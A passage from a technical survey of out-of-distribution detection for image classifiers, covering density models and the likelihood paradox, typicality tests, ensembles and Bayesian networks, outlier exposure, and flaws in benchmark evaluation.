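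| Clipping and scaling | Is the evidence still strong when a few extreme activations count for less? | Features and last-layer weights | Usually a setting such as the clipping level |
| Catalyst, DAVIS | Do the activations look normal before averaging? | Activation grids, plus whatever the base score needs | A few settings |
| Mahalanobis | How far is the nearest class, relative to normal variation? | Features | Class means and covariance from labelled training data |
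| Nearest neighbours | Did training include inputs with similar features? | Features | Stored features of the training data |
| ViM | Are the features unusual and the logits weak? | Features and logits | Main feature directions and one constant from training data |

None of these questions is whether the input is legal.

The choice of score often depends on which of the classifier's outputs are available. Someone who uses a classifier through an online service may receive only the probabilities. These determine the logits up to a constant added to every class, so the user can recompute the probabilities at any temperature but can't compute the maximum logit or the energy. For example, inputs with logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) produce the same probabilities, so the user can't distinguish them by any score.

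## Do density models, ensembles or training on outliers add what a classifier lacks?

An ordinary classifier learns features that help it tell its classes apart. The scores in the previous section rely on those features, so they can miss anything the classifier did not need to represent for that task. Developers can add a density model of the training inputs, an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, or examples of inputs that the system should reject.

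### How a generative model scores an input

A density model estimates p(x), or how often the training source produces inputs like x. A system can use this estimate to check its inputs by refusing to predict when p(x) is low, an idea that *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The check requires no labels or OOD examples. The density model adds information about the inputs that doesn't help to separate the classes. For example, if nearly all the training photos of cats and dogs show the inside of a house, training encourages a density model to capture that fact, but not a cat-or-dog classifier.

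A normalising flow is a density model built from an invertible network f. It turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, and training makes the lists for training images look like samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

ln p(x) = ln N(z) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|,

where N is the Gaussian density and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, an interval of width 0.1 around x becomes an interval of width 0.2, so the density of x is twice the Gaussian density of z.

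Other generative models reach a score differently:

- An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities.
- A variational autoencoder gives a lower bound on ln p(x), or the developer can use the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt version, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To score an image, the detector adds noise, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original or the noisy version. It can repeat this at many noise levels.

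### House numbers that score higher than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and measured its densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and photos of house numbers (SVHN) averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gives a house number roughly 2^3,300 times the density it gives a CIFAR-10 test image.

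A second Glow, trained on photos of clothing, averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits, where fewer bits mean higher density. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN ranked the same pairs of datasets in the same wrong order. However, the error occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower density. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

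Newer density models can still assign higher density to out-of-distribution images than to images like those they were trained on. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern type of flow on CIFAR-10 and used its density to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.105, so reversing the detector's decisions would have worked much better. The problem may mostly affect images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

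Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result by how much the pixel values vary. Suppose a density model is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance v, its average log-density is

−½ ln(2π) − v/2.

A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average log density of −1.419 on its own training data and −1.044 on data with the same mean but variance 0.25. The narrower data get a higher density because they are closer to the peak. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photos have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximation predicts that house numbers will have the higher density whatever the parameters. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the density of both datasets by making the images greyer.

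Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula. Let P be the training distribution, Q an OOD distribution and p_θ the model's density. Then

E_P[ln p_θ(x)] − E_Q[ln p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, which is higher for more varied data. A density-based detector needs the left-hand side to be positive. In the Gaussian example the model is perfect, so KL(P‖p_θ) is zero. KL(Q‖p_θ) is 0.318 and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.693, which gives −0.375. A perfect model can therefore rank simple OOD data above its own training data.

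Adding noise to an image raises entropy, and Kim and Yoon use this to correct the ranking. Their method compares each input with stored training images, using features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. It then adds more noise to inputs that look less similar, and uses the flow's density as the score. But the method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, without the image. In that case the image affects only the amount of noise, so the useful information must come from the feature comparison.

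### Why p(x) alone cannot decide

Suppose a share π of all inputs come from an OOD source with density q(x), and the rest come from the training source. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

The answer depends on how p(x) compares with q(x). In this invented example, half of all inputs are OOD.

| Photo | p(x) | q(x) | Probability that it is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% |
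| B | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1% |

A detector that uses only p(x) ranks photo B as more suspicious. Ranking inputs by p(x)/q(x) instead catches the largest possible share of inputs from Q at every false-alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Using p(x) alone gives the same ranking only if q(x) is constant, meaning that OOD images are spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values. Images from such a source would look like random noise, unlike most illegal inputs.

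Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) explain in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a sensor reading x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we store z = x² instead, the density of z is 1/(2x), which is 5 for a reading of 0.1 and 0.56 for a reading of 0.9. The reading of 0.9 now looks nine times less likely than the reading of 0.1, although the sensor has not changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable recoding can make any density flat or rank the points by density in any order.

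For images, the choice of colour system can change the scores. Dauncey (2024) points out in *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* that converting from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value spreads dark colours over a larger volume, so images with dark patches have a much lower density. A ratio p(x)/q(x) doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

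Coordinates don't fully explain the house-number result, though. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and it still gave house numbers the higher probabilities, even though recoding the values doesn't change them. Recoding also can't raise the density of an input that the training source never produces, since a density of zero stays zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use this point to argue that a detector with the correct density could still be perfect if the two sources never produced the same input.

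Finally, an input can have high density without being typical. For example, a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the centre. The density there is e^1,536 times as high as at a distance of √3,072, or about 55.4. But more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, because there is so much more space at that distance, and nobody would ever see a sample close to the centre.

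### Typicality tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose rejecting inputs whose density is unusually low or unusually high. The test computes

|−ln p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −ln p(x) over the training set, and rejects the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

They tested batches of images from a single source, comparing the average of −ln p(x) over each batch with H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. A photo app usually has to check uploads one at a time, which is harder.

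An image can have a typical density without being a typical image. For Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CIFAR-10 photos had almost the same distribution of densities as the portraits, so the test couldn't separate them. Dauncey gives a simpler example. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the expected number of heads, so its probability is typical, but anyone who saw it would suspect that the flips were not independent.

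### Ratios and tests on the noise

A density ratio needs a substitute for q(x), and Zhang and colleagues describe several. A developer can train a second density model on perturbed copies of the training data or on a large, general image collection, or use an image compressor, since simple images make small files. With PNG compression, the score is −log₂ p(x) minus the file size, both in bits per dimension. This correction penalises images whose density is high merely because they are simple.

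A likelihood ratio adds information through its background model or compressor, and the detector works only as well as that model or compressor matches the real OOD inputs. Another correction averages the log-densities from an ensemble of density models and subtracts their variance.

Bomatter and colleagues test the noise that a flow produces instead of the density. Their flow turns an image into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent samples from a standard Gaussian if the image is ID. The method checks this in two ways:

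1. It compares the distribution of the 3,072 numbers with a Gaussian curve.
2. It looks for correlations between them, which appear as strong frequencies in their power spectrum.

It ranks each result against those of held-out ID images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. In the Gaussian example above, it would reject the centre point, because 3,072 zeros don't look like random samples.

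Bomatter and colleagues compared the methods on six pairs of datasets, one image at a time. The table gives AUROC.

| Trained on | OOD images | Density | Typicality | PNG correction | Ensemble correction | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Portraits | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
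| House numbers | Portraits | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| Portraits | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Portraits | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The PNG correction improves detection for the CIFAR-10 model but worsens it for the portrait model. A developer who tested it only on the famous pair of CIFAR-10 and house numbers would have missed this. The noise test was best on five of the six pairs, but its score of 0.671 for portraits is still weak. It also tends to reject ID images with large areas of plain background, because the flow doesn't turn these into proper Gaussian noise.

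All the likelihood-based corrections reduce a large model's output to one or a few numbers, as *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes. Fitting a density model to a classifier's features instead of to pixels makes the score less sensitive to plain backgrounds and smooth textures. Shao, Song and Ermon did this in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) and found that classification errors tend to occur where the features have low probability. But such a model can't recover information that the classifier's features have lost.

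### Diffusion models at many noise levels

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a diffusion model to collect many measurements from each image. Their detector, DISC, works as follows:

1. Add a known amount of noise to the image.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image.
3. Compare the noisy image with the estimate in several ways, including pixel error, visual similarity and texture.
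4. Repeat this at other noise levels and put all the results in one list.
5. Score the list with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, which they fitted to lists from ID images.

A little noise mainly removes fine texture, while a lot leaves only coarse structure, so measurements at several noise levels can detect different kinds of change.

Trained on ImageNet, DISC averaged an AUROC of 0.740 over five OOD sets, against 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. Trained on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.826, which was no better than the result from using the largest softmax probability and below the Mahalanobis score's 0.842. These averages are low partly because the OOD sets include difficult cases such as mirrored CIFAR-10 images, which many developers would want a model to accept.

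DISC has a clearer advantage in identifying the kind of shift. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network on the DISC measurements from labelled examples of ImageNet and the OOD sets, and it identified the correct set 62% of the time. With the combined scores of all the classifier-based detectors, the same procedure achieved 34%. A system could use this to clean up a noisy image but discard an irrelevant one. The method requires labelled examples of each kind of shift in advance.

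Diffusion detectors can also respond to artefacts of how the test images were prepared. Bomatter and colleagues describe one such detector, DiffPath, which separated CIFAR-10 from portraits with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead. Enlarging blurs images, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise blur.

### What no detector can do without assumptions

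Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails against some OOD source, even if the detector has access to the exact training distribution P. For any score that gives the same value to many different inputs, some other distribution Q produces exactly the same distribution of scores as P. At any threshold, the detector then rejects equal shares of inputs from P and Q, which is no better than guessing.

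In one example, P is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin. Each sample from Q is a point from P moved onto a fixed diagonal line, at the same distance from the origin. The density p(x) depends only on that distance, so it has the same distribution under P and Q. A detector based on p(x) therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, even though all the points from Q lie on one line. The typicality test also fails, because it too uses only p(x).

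Detectors can still be useful against aeroplanes despite this result, because Q is constructed to defeat a particular score. A different score might detect Q easily. But no detector can work against all OOD inputs, so developers have to say which OOD sources matter to them. For a cat-or-dog app, these might include aeroplanes and selfies but not a source that produces only ginger cats. Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that several OOD sources can produce the same scores, so a single score can't always distinguish them.

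Zhang and colleagues also disagree with the typicality explanation for the house numbers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) is among the papers that start from the fact that a model's typical set and high-density region may differ. On that view, house numbers could have high density even under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and still be so rare as a group that none ever appears in a sample.

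One objection is that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 flips contain about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads is not in the typical set, although it is more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with it gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't explain why the sequence of 100 heads should count as OOD and the one it replaced should not.

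Zhang and colleagues also find it implausible that CIFAR-10's source would ever produce a house number. If it never does, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any density the model gives them is an error. A tiny error can be enough to make OOD images more probable than training images. Suppose the training source produces a million different images with equal probability, an OOD source has 100 images, and the model moves 0.01% of the total probability from the training images to the OOD ones. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each training image. Only about one in 10,000 generated images would be OOD, and the average log-probability of the training images would fall by only 0.0001.

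Nobody can check directly whether the two sources overlap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Both explanations are consistent with models trained on CIFAR-10 not generating house numbers. If estimation error is the cause, a good enough density model would solve the problem, but the example suggests that we couldn't tell from its generated images or test score whether it was good enough. The continued failure of newer flows is therefore consistent with both explanations too.

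A more accurate density model can even be a worse detector when the sources do overlap. Zhang and colleagues generated training data with a model, so they knew the data's true density. That density separated the data from portraits with an AUROC of 0.96, while a less accurate model trained on the same data reached 0.98.

### Disagreement between networks

Two networks with the same generalisation error can give different answers outside the training distribution. To detect such differences, the developer trains an ensemble of networks on the same data, usually from different starting weights, and measures how much their predictions disagree on a new input.

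A Bayesian neural network does something similar with a probability distribution over its weights. The developer chooses a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. In practice, software approximates the posterior and samples networks from it to use like the members of an ensemble.

Let p̄ᵢ be the average of the members' probabilities for class i. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compare two scores. Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty:

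H(p̄) = −Σ p̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ.

Mutual information is the part that comes from disagreement:

mutual information = H(p̄) − average entropy of the individual members.

The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the noise in the labels, which arises, for example, when a photo is too blurry for anyone to tell what it shows. The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which network is right. Here is an invented example with two members.

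| Photo | Member 1: cat, dog | Member 2: cat, dog | Predictive entropy | Label noise | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Blurry pet | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Aeroplane 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Aeroplane 2 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish the blurry pet from the first aeroplane, but mutual information can. Neither score detects the second aeroplane, because both ensemble members confidently classify it as a cat.

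An ensemble shows how firmly the training data, the network's design and the prior determine the answer, but it adds no new data. If all its members share a bias that is wrong for aeroplanes, they will give the same wrong answer. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with density models in 2018. They averaged five separately trained Glow models, and the house numbers still had higher density than the CIFAR-10 images. Ensembles of safety classifiers for language models, covered in a later section, also depend on disagreement between members.

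Raina and Schmah tested whether Bayesian neural networks help detect OOD inputs when training data are scarce. They trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits and a larger one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and sampled 500 networks from each posterior. The table shows AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets for each task.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 examples | CIFAR-10, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one ordinary network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
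| Predictive entropy | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Largest logit of one ordinary network | 0.504 | 0.907 |
| Largest logit after averaging the sampled networks | 0.935 | 0.926 |

On MNIST the improvement is large. Some of it may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier, since its accuracy was 95.2% against 88.3% for the ordinary network. With 5,000 training digits the accuracies were much closer (97.9% and 97.0%), but the average AUROC was still 0.956 for predictive entropy against 0.794 for the ordinary entropy, so accuracy probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

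On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from weights trained on ImageNet, the Bayesian method improved the entropy score by only 0.007. Those weights already contain information from a much larger set of photos, so the Bayesian method has less to add.

Mutual information did much worse than plain entropy on CIFAR-10, although it is supposed to isolate the uncertainty that matters for OOD detection. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, a simple Gaussian for each weight, which may not allow the sampled networks to differ in the right ways. They used a more flexible prior for MNIST, but the two experiments also differ in data, network and starting weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

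The choice between entropy and mutual information matters less if the networks' outputs don't contain the needed information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this wider problem, and the next section covers its experiments.

### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. Besides the labelled ID examples, the developer collects outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. For K classes, the loss is

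average over ID examples of −ln p_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ ln pᵢ(x).

Here pᵢ(x) is the softmax probability of class i, y is the correct label, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for an outlier. For an aeroplane in the outlier set, cat and dog probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. After training, the detector can use the largest softmax probability as before.

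An alternative is to add an extra class, "none of these", and train it on the outliers. The score is then the probability of this class. ViM also has such a class, but calculates its logit from the training features instead of learning it from outliers.

Both methods can be understood as ways to estimate a density ratio without a density model. Let o(x) be the density of the outliers, p(x) the density of the training inputs, and r = λ · o(x)/p(x). If the network is flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly, outlier exposure gives class i the probability

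pᵢ(x) = (Pr(i | x) + r/K) / (1 + r),

where Pr(i | x) is the true probability of class i for a training input x. If the extra class gets the same weight λ in the loss, its probability is r/(1 + r).

| Input | r | Largest probability with outlier exposure | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, unlike the outliers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Would be a clear cat, but as common among weighted outliers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
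| Much more common among outliers | 9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Blurry pet, unlike the outliers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With outlier exposure, the blurry pet gets a lower top probability than an input that is nine times as common among the weighted outliers. The extra class separates the two cases. Outlier exposure's failure to separate them may not be a drawback for a system that should also abstain on blurry pets.

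Training on outliers adds information about o(x), the distribution of the outliers. If the outliers resemble the illegal inputs that users will send, the network can learn the ratio of p(x) to o(x) that it needs. Where both are close to zero, training does not determine this ratio, and the network has to extrapolate. A cat-or-dog classifier trained with aeroplanes and cars as outliers might therefore still label an X-ray "cat". Zhang and colleagues similarly object that all detectors based on classifiers have to extrapolate to the inputs that OOD detection is supposed to catch.

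Training on outliers also corrects density models. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that Hendrycks and colleagues had reduced the problem with house numbers by showing a density model outliers during training. Zhang and colleagues later trained a version of PixelCNN to give OOD images low likelihood, and it could still give ID images high likelihood. The architecture can therefore represent a density model that ranks these images correctly, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. Developers can't infer from a model's success on the training outliers how it will rank a new kind of image.

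Some methods generate outliers instead of collecting them. The simplest way is to perturb ID images. Other methods sample feature vectors from the sparse edges of each class, or use an image generator to create pictures that resemble the training classes but don't belong to them. Generated outliers can be closer to the ID data than any a developer would find, which forces the network to learn a tighter boundary. But developers can't tell from them what users will send. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that detectors trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain OOD datasets.

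A person who chooses the outliers can also give the network information about which inputs are legal. Neither a density model nor an ensemble can get this information from the training inputs alone. A developer who knows that hairless cats are rare but legal can label a few hundred of them "cat" and put aeroplanes in the outlier set. An outlier set from an unfiltered web search may also contain hairless cats, and the network will then learn to reject them.

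## How well do detectors work in tests, and why do they fail?

Researchers usually test a detector on a classifier trained on one dataset, treating held-out images from that dataset as ID and images from several other datasets as OOD. They compute AUROC and FPR95 separately for each OOD dataset. Zhang and colleagues standardised this procedure in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. For ImageNet classifiers, the usual near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the usual far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

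### The best current results

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combines eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors. This table shows the best result any detector achieved with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight.

| OOD dataset | Group | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
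| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | near | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are a little optimistic because the best detector differs between rows, and a developer has to choose one before seeing any OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis score with normalised features had the lowest FPR95 in four rows, ViM in two, and a detector called NECO in one.

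Results also depend heavily on the classifier. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the best results so far for Swin-T, a much smaller network, but its detector misses 41.9% of NINCO and 70.0% of SSB-hard, compared with 15.2% of iNaturalist. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. Its detector misses 60.9% of NINCO and 18.2% of Textures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, it misses 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images but almost none of the MNIST digits.

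The images in the last row of the table come from ImageNet's validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators review 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators decided that 962 showed an ImageNet class and that 980 were too ambiguous to use. The other 655 clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a type of fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of these images, even when Rozumnyi and colleagues added eight vision-language models.

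These images are illegal but not OOD, since they come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, in which case classifiers have been trained to label Denison barbs as electric rays. Human labellers also got these images wrong, so 65% probably overstates the miss rate for ordinary photos of new classes.

### Test sets with the wrong images in them

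Many popular OOD test sets contain ID images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf et al., 2023) found that in some OOD sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes. If exactly half did, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept 95% of that half. Its FPR95 would be about 47.5%, even though it accepted no truly OOD images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement and checked every image for ID objects. They also cleaned samples of 11 existing sets, which Rozumnyi and colleagues merged into one. The best detector for EVA02-L missed 12.2% of the merged set, while the lowest miss rates for the same model on the full versions of the 11 sets averaged 22.6%. The two figures weight the sets differently, but they suggest that much of the measured error came from bad test images. Such images may be why Textures, an uncleaned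 far-OOD set, appears harder than NINCO in the table.

A mistake in how researchers split the data can reverse a result. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the OOD class. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from both the training and reference data and retrained, AUROC rose to 0.911.

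Two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. Their images may come from different cameras or websites, and a detector can do well by responding to those differences. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tries to remove these differences by taking its OOD images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection built in the same way as ImageNet, and selecting classes by hand. On this set, many modern detectors responded more to covariate shift than to new classes, and many of them no longer did better than older methods. A cat-or-dog app with such a detector might reject a blurry photo of a cat and accept a sharp photo of a fox.

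Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that tests often use a different threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. Setting the threshold from ID data, as in the definition of FPR95 used here, avoids this problem. AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, so two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves so small a gap that a slightly wrong threshold causes many errors.

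### Tuning on OOD data

Many detectors have settings that OpenOOD can choose automatically using ID and OOD validation images. Some methods fit a whole classifier to OOD examples. Researchers usually test the classifier on other images from the same OOD dataset. This shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images, but it may have learned to recognise that dataset.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted detectors to half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only to the other OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six types of CIFAR-100 classifier. The detector in the top row has no settings and uses the ratio of the smallest Mahalanobis distance to the variance of the distances to all classes.

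| What they fitted to OOD images | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

For ImageNet, fitting a linear classifier appears to improve AUROC by 9.8 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points on a new OOD set. For CIFAR-100, the apparent gain is 13.7 points, but AUROC falls by 6.1 points on a new OOD set.

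Tuning a single constant is much less of a problem. When Lee and Kang chose the constant on OpenOOD's separate validation set, their test results were not inflated. The usual practice therefore seems acceptable for detectors with one tuned constant, but not for those that learn many weights from OOD examples.

### Rankings change with the classifier

Most detectors were developed on a few standard networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests how well they transfer, using 21 detectors and 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and recipe explained 21%, far more than the choice of detector or recipe alone.

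SCALE had the best average rank (5.2 out of 21), but it and several similar detectors performed at or near their best with the original training recipe. These methods rely on patterns in the activations that newer recipes change. For example, MixUp trains on blends of two images. This tends to make the largest logits of different images more alike, leaving less information for a logit-based score to use. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistics from many layers, ranked second (6.5) and was more consistent.

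Among the most accurate models in the study, detection gets only slightly worse on average as accuracy rises, although the decline is pronounced for SCALE and ReAct. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.08 for models above the original recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 0.38 for models below it.

Changing the type of network can have a bigger effect. ASH was among the best four detectors in the ResNet-50 study, but *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that its average AUROC on Swin-T is 0.454, which is worse than chance. Energy did better than the largest softmax probability when Liu and colleagues introduced it, but on ConvNeXt-B, *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 0.526 for energy and 0.823 for the largest softmax probability.

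Which detector will work best may be partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used eight measurements of each classifier's last layer, such as how tightly the features of a class cluster together, to predict a shortlist of good detectors without any OOD data for that classifier. They fitted the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another. The average gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed detector. This comparison favours the shortlist, because a developer would still have to choose one detector from it.

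### Li and colleagues' objection

Better test sets would fix many of these problems. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also covers generative models.

They argue that an OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but that scores computed from a classifier measure something else. Softmax probabilities and logits measure how sure the classifier is of its choice of class, and feature distances measure how unusual the input's features are. An aeroplane can look nothing like a cat or a dog and still have the few features that the classifier uses to recognise cats. The classifier then confidently labels it a cat,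 and its features lie close to the cat mean, so detectors using either kind of score accept it.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then used dogs as the OOD class. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, because "has fur" is enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

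Because a network with three classes is an extreme case, Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on four ImageNet classifiers, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD sets. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD images using features of both and labels that an ordinary detector doesn't have. They reason that if even the oracle fails on held-out images, the features don't contain the information needed to tell ID from OOD. The oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 1, which they call the irreducible error, was substantial on the harder OOD sets.

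The oracle usually did much better than the Mahalanobis score, so the features often contain useful information that the score doesn't use. Li and colleagues attribute most of this gap to irrelevant features. The score adds up differences in all directions, including many in which ID and OOD images don't differ. When they kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can't tell which directions to keep.

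Balachandran found a similar gap for text. In one test, the OOD class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. A linear classifier with access to the labels separated them from the ID posts with an AUROC of 0.882, while the detectors without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

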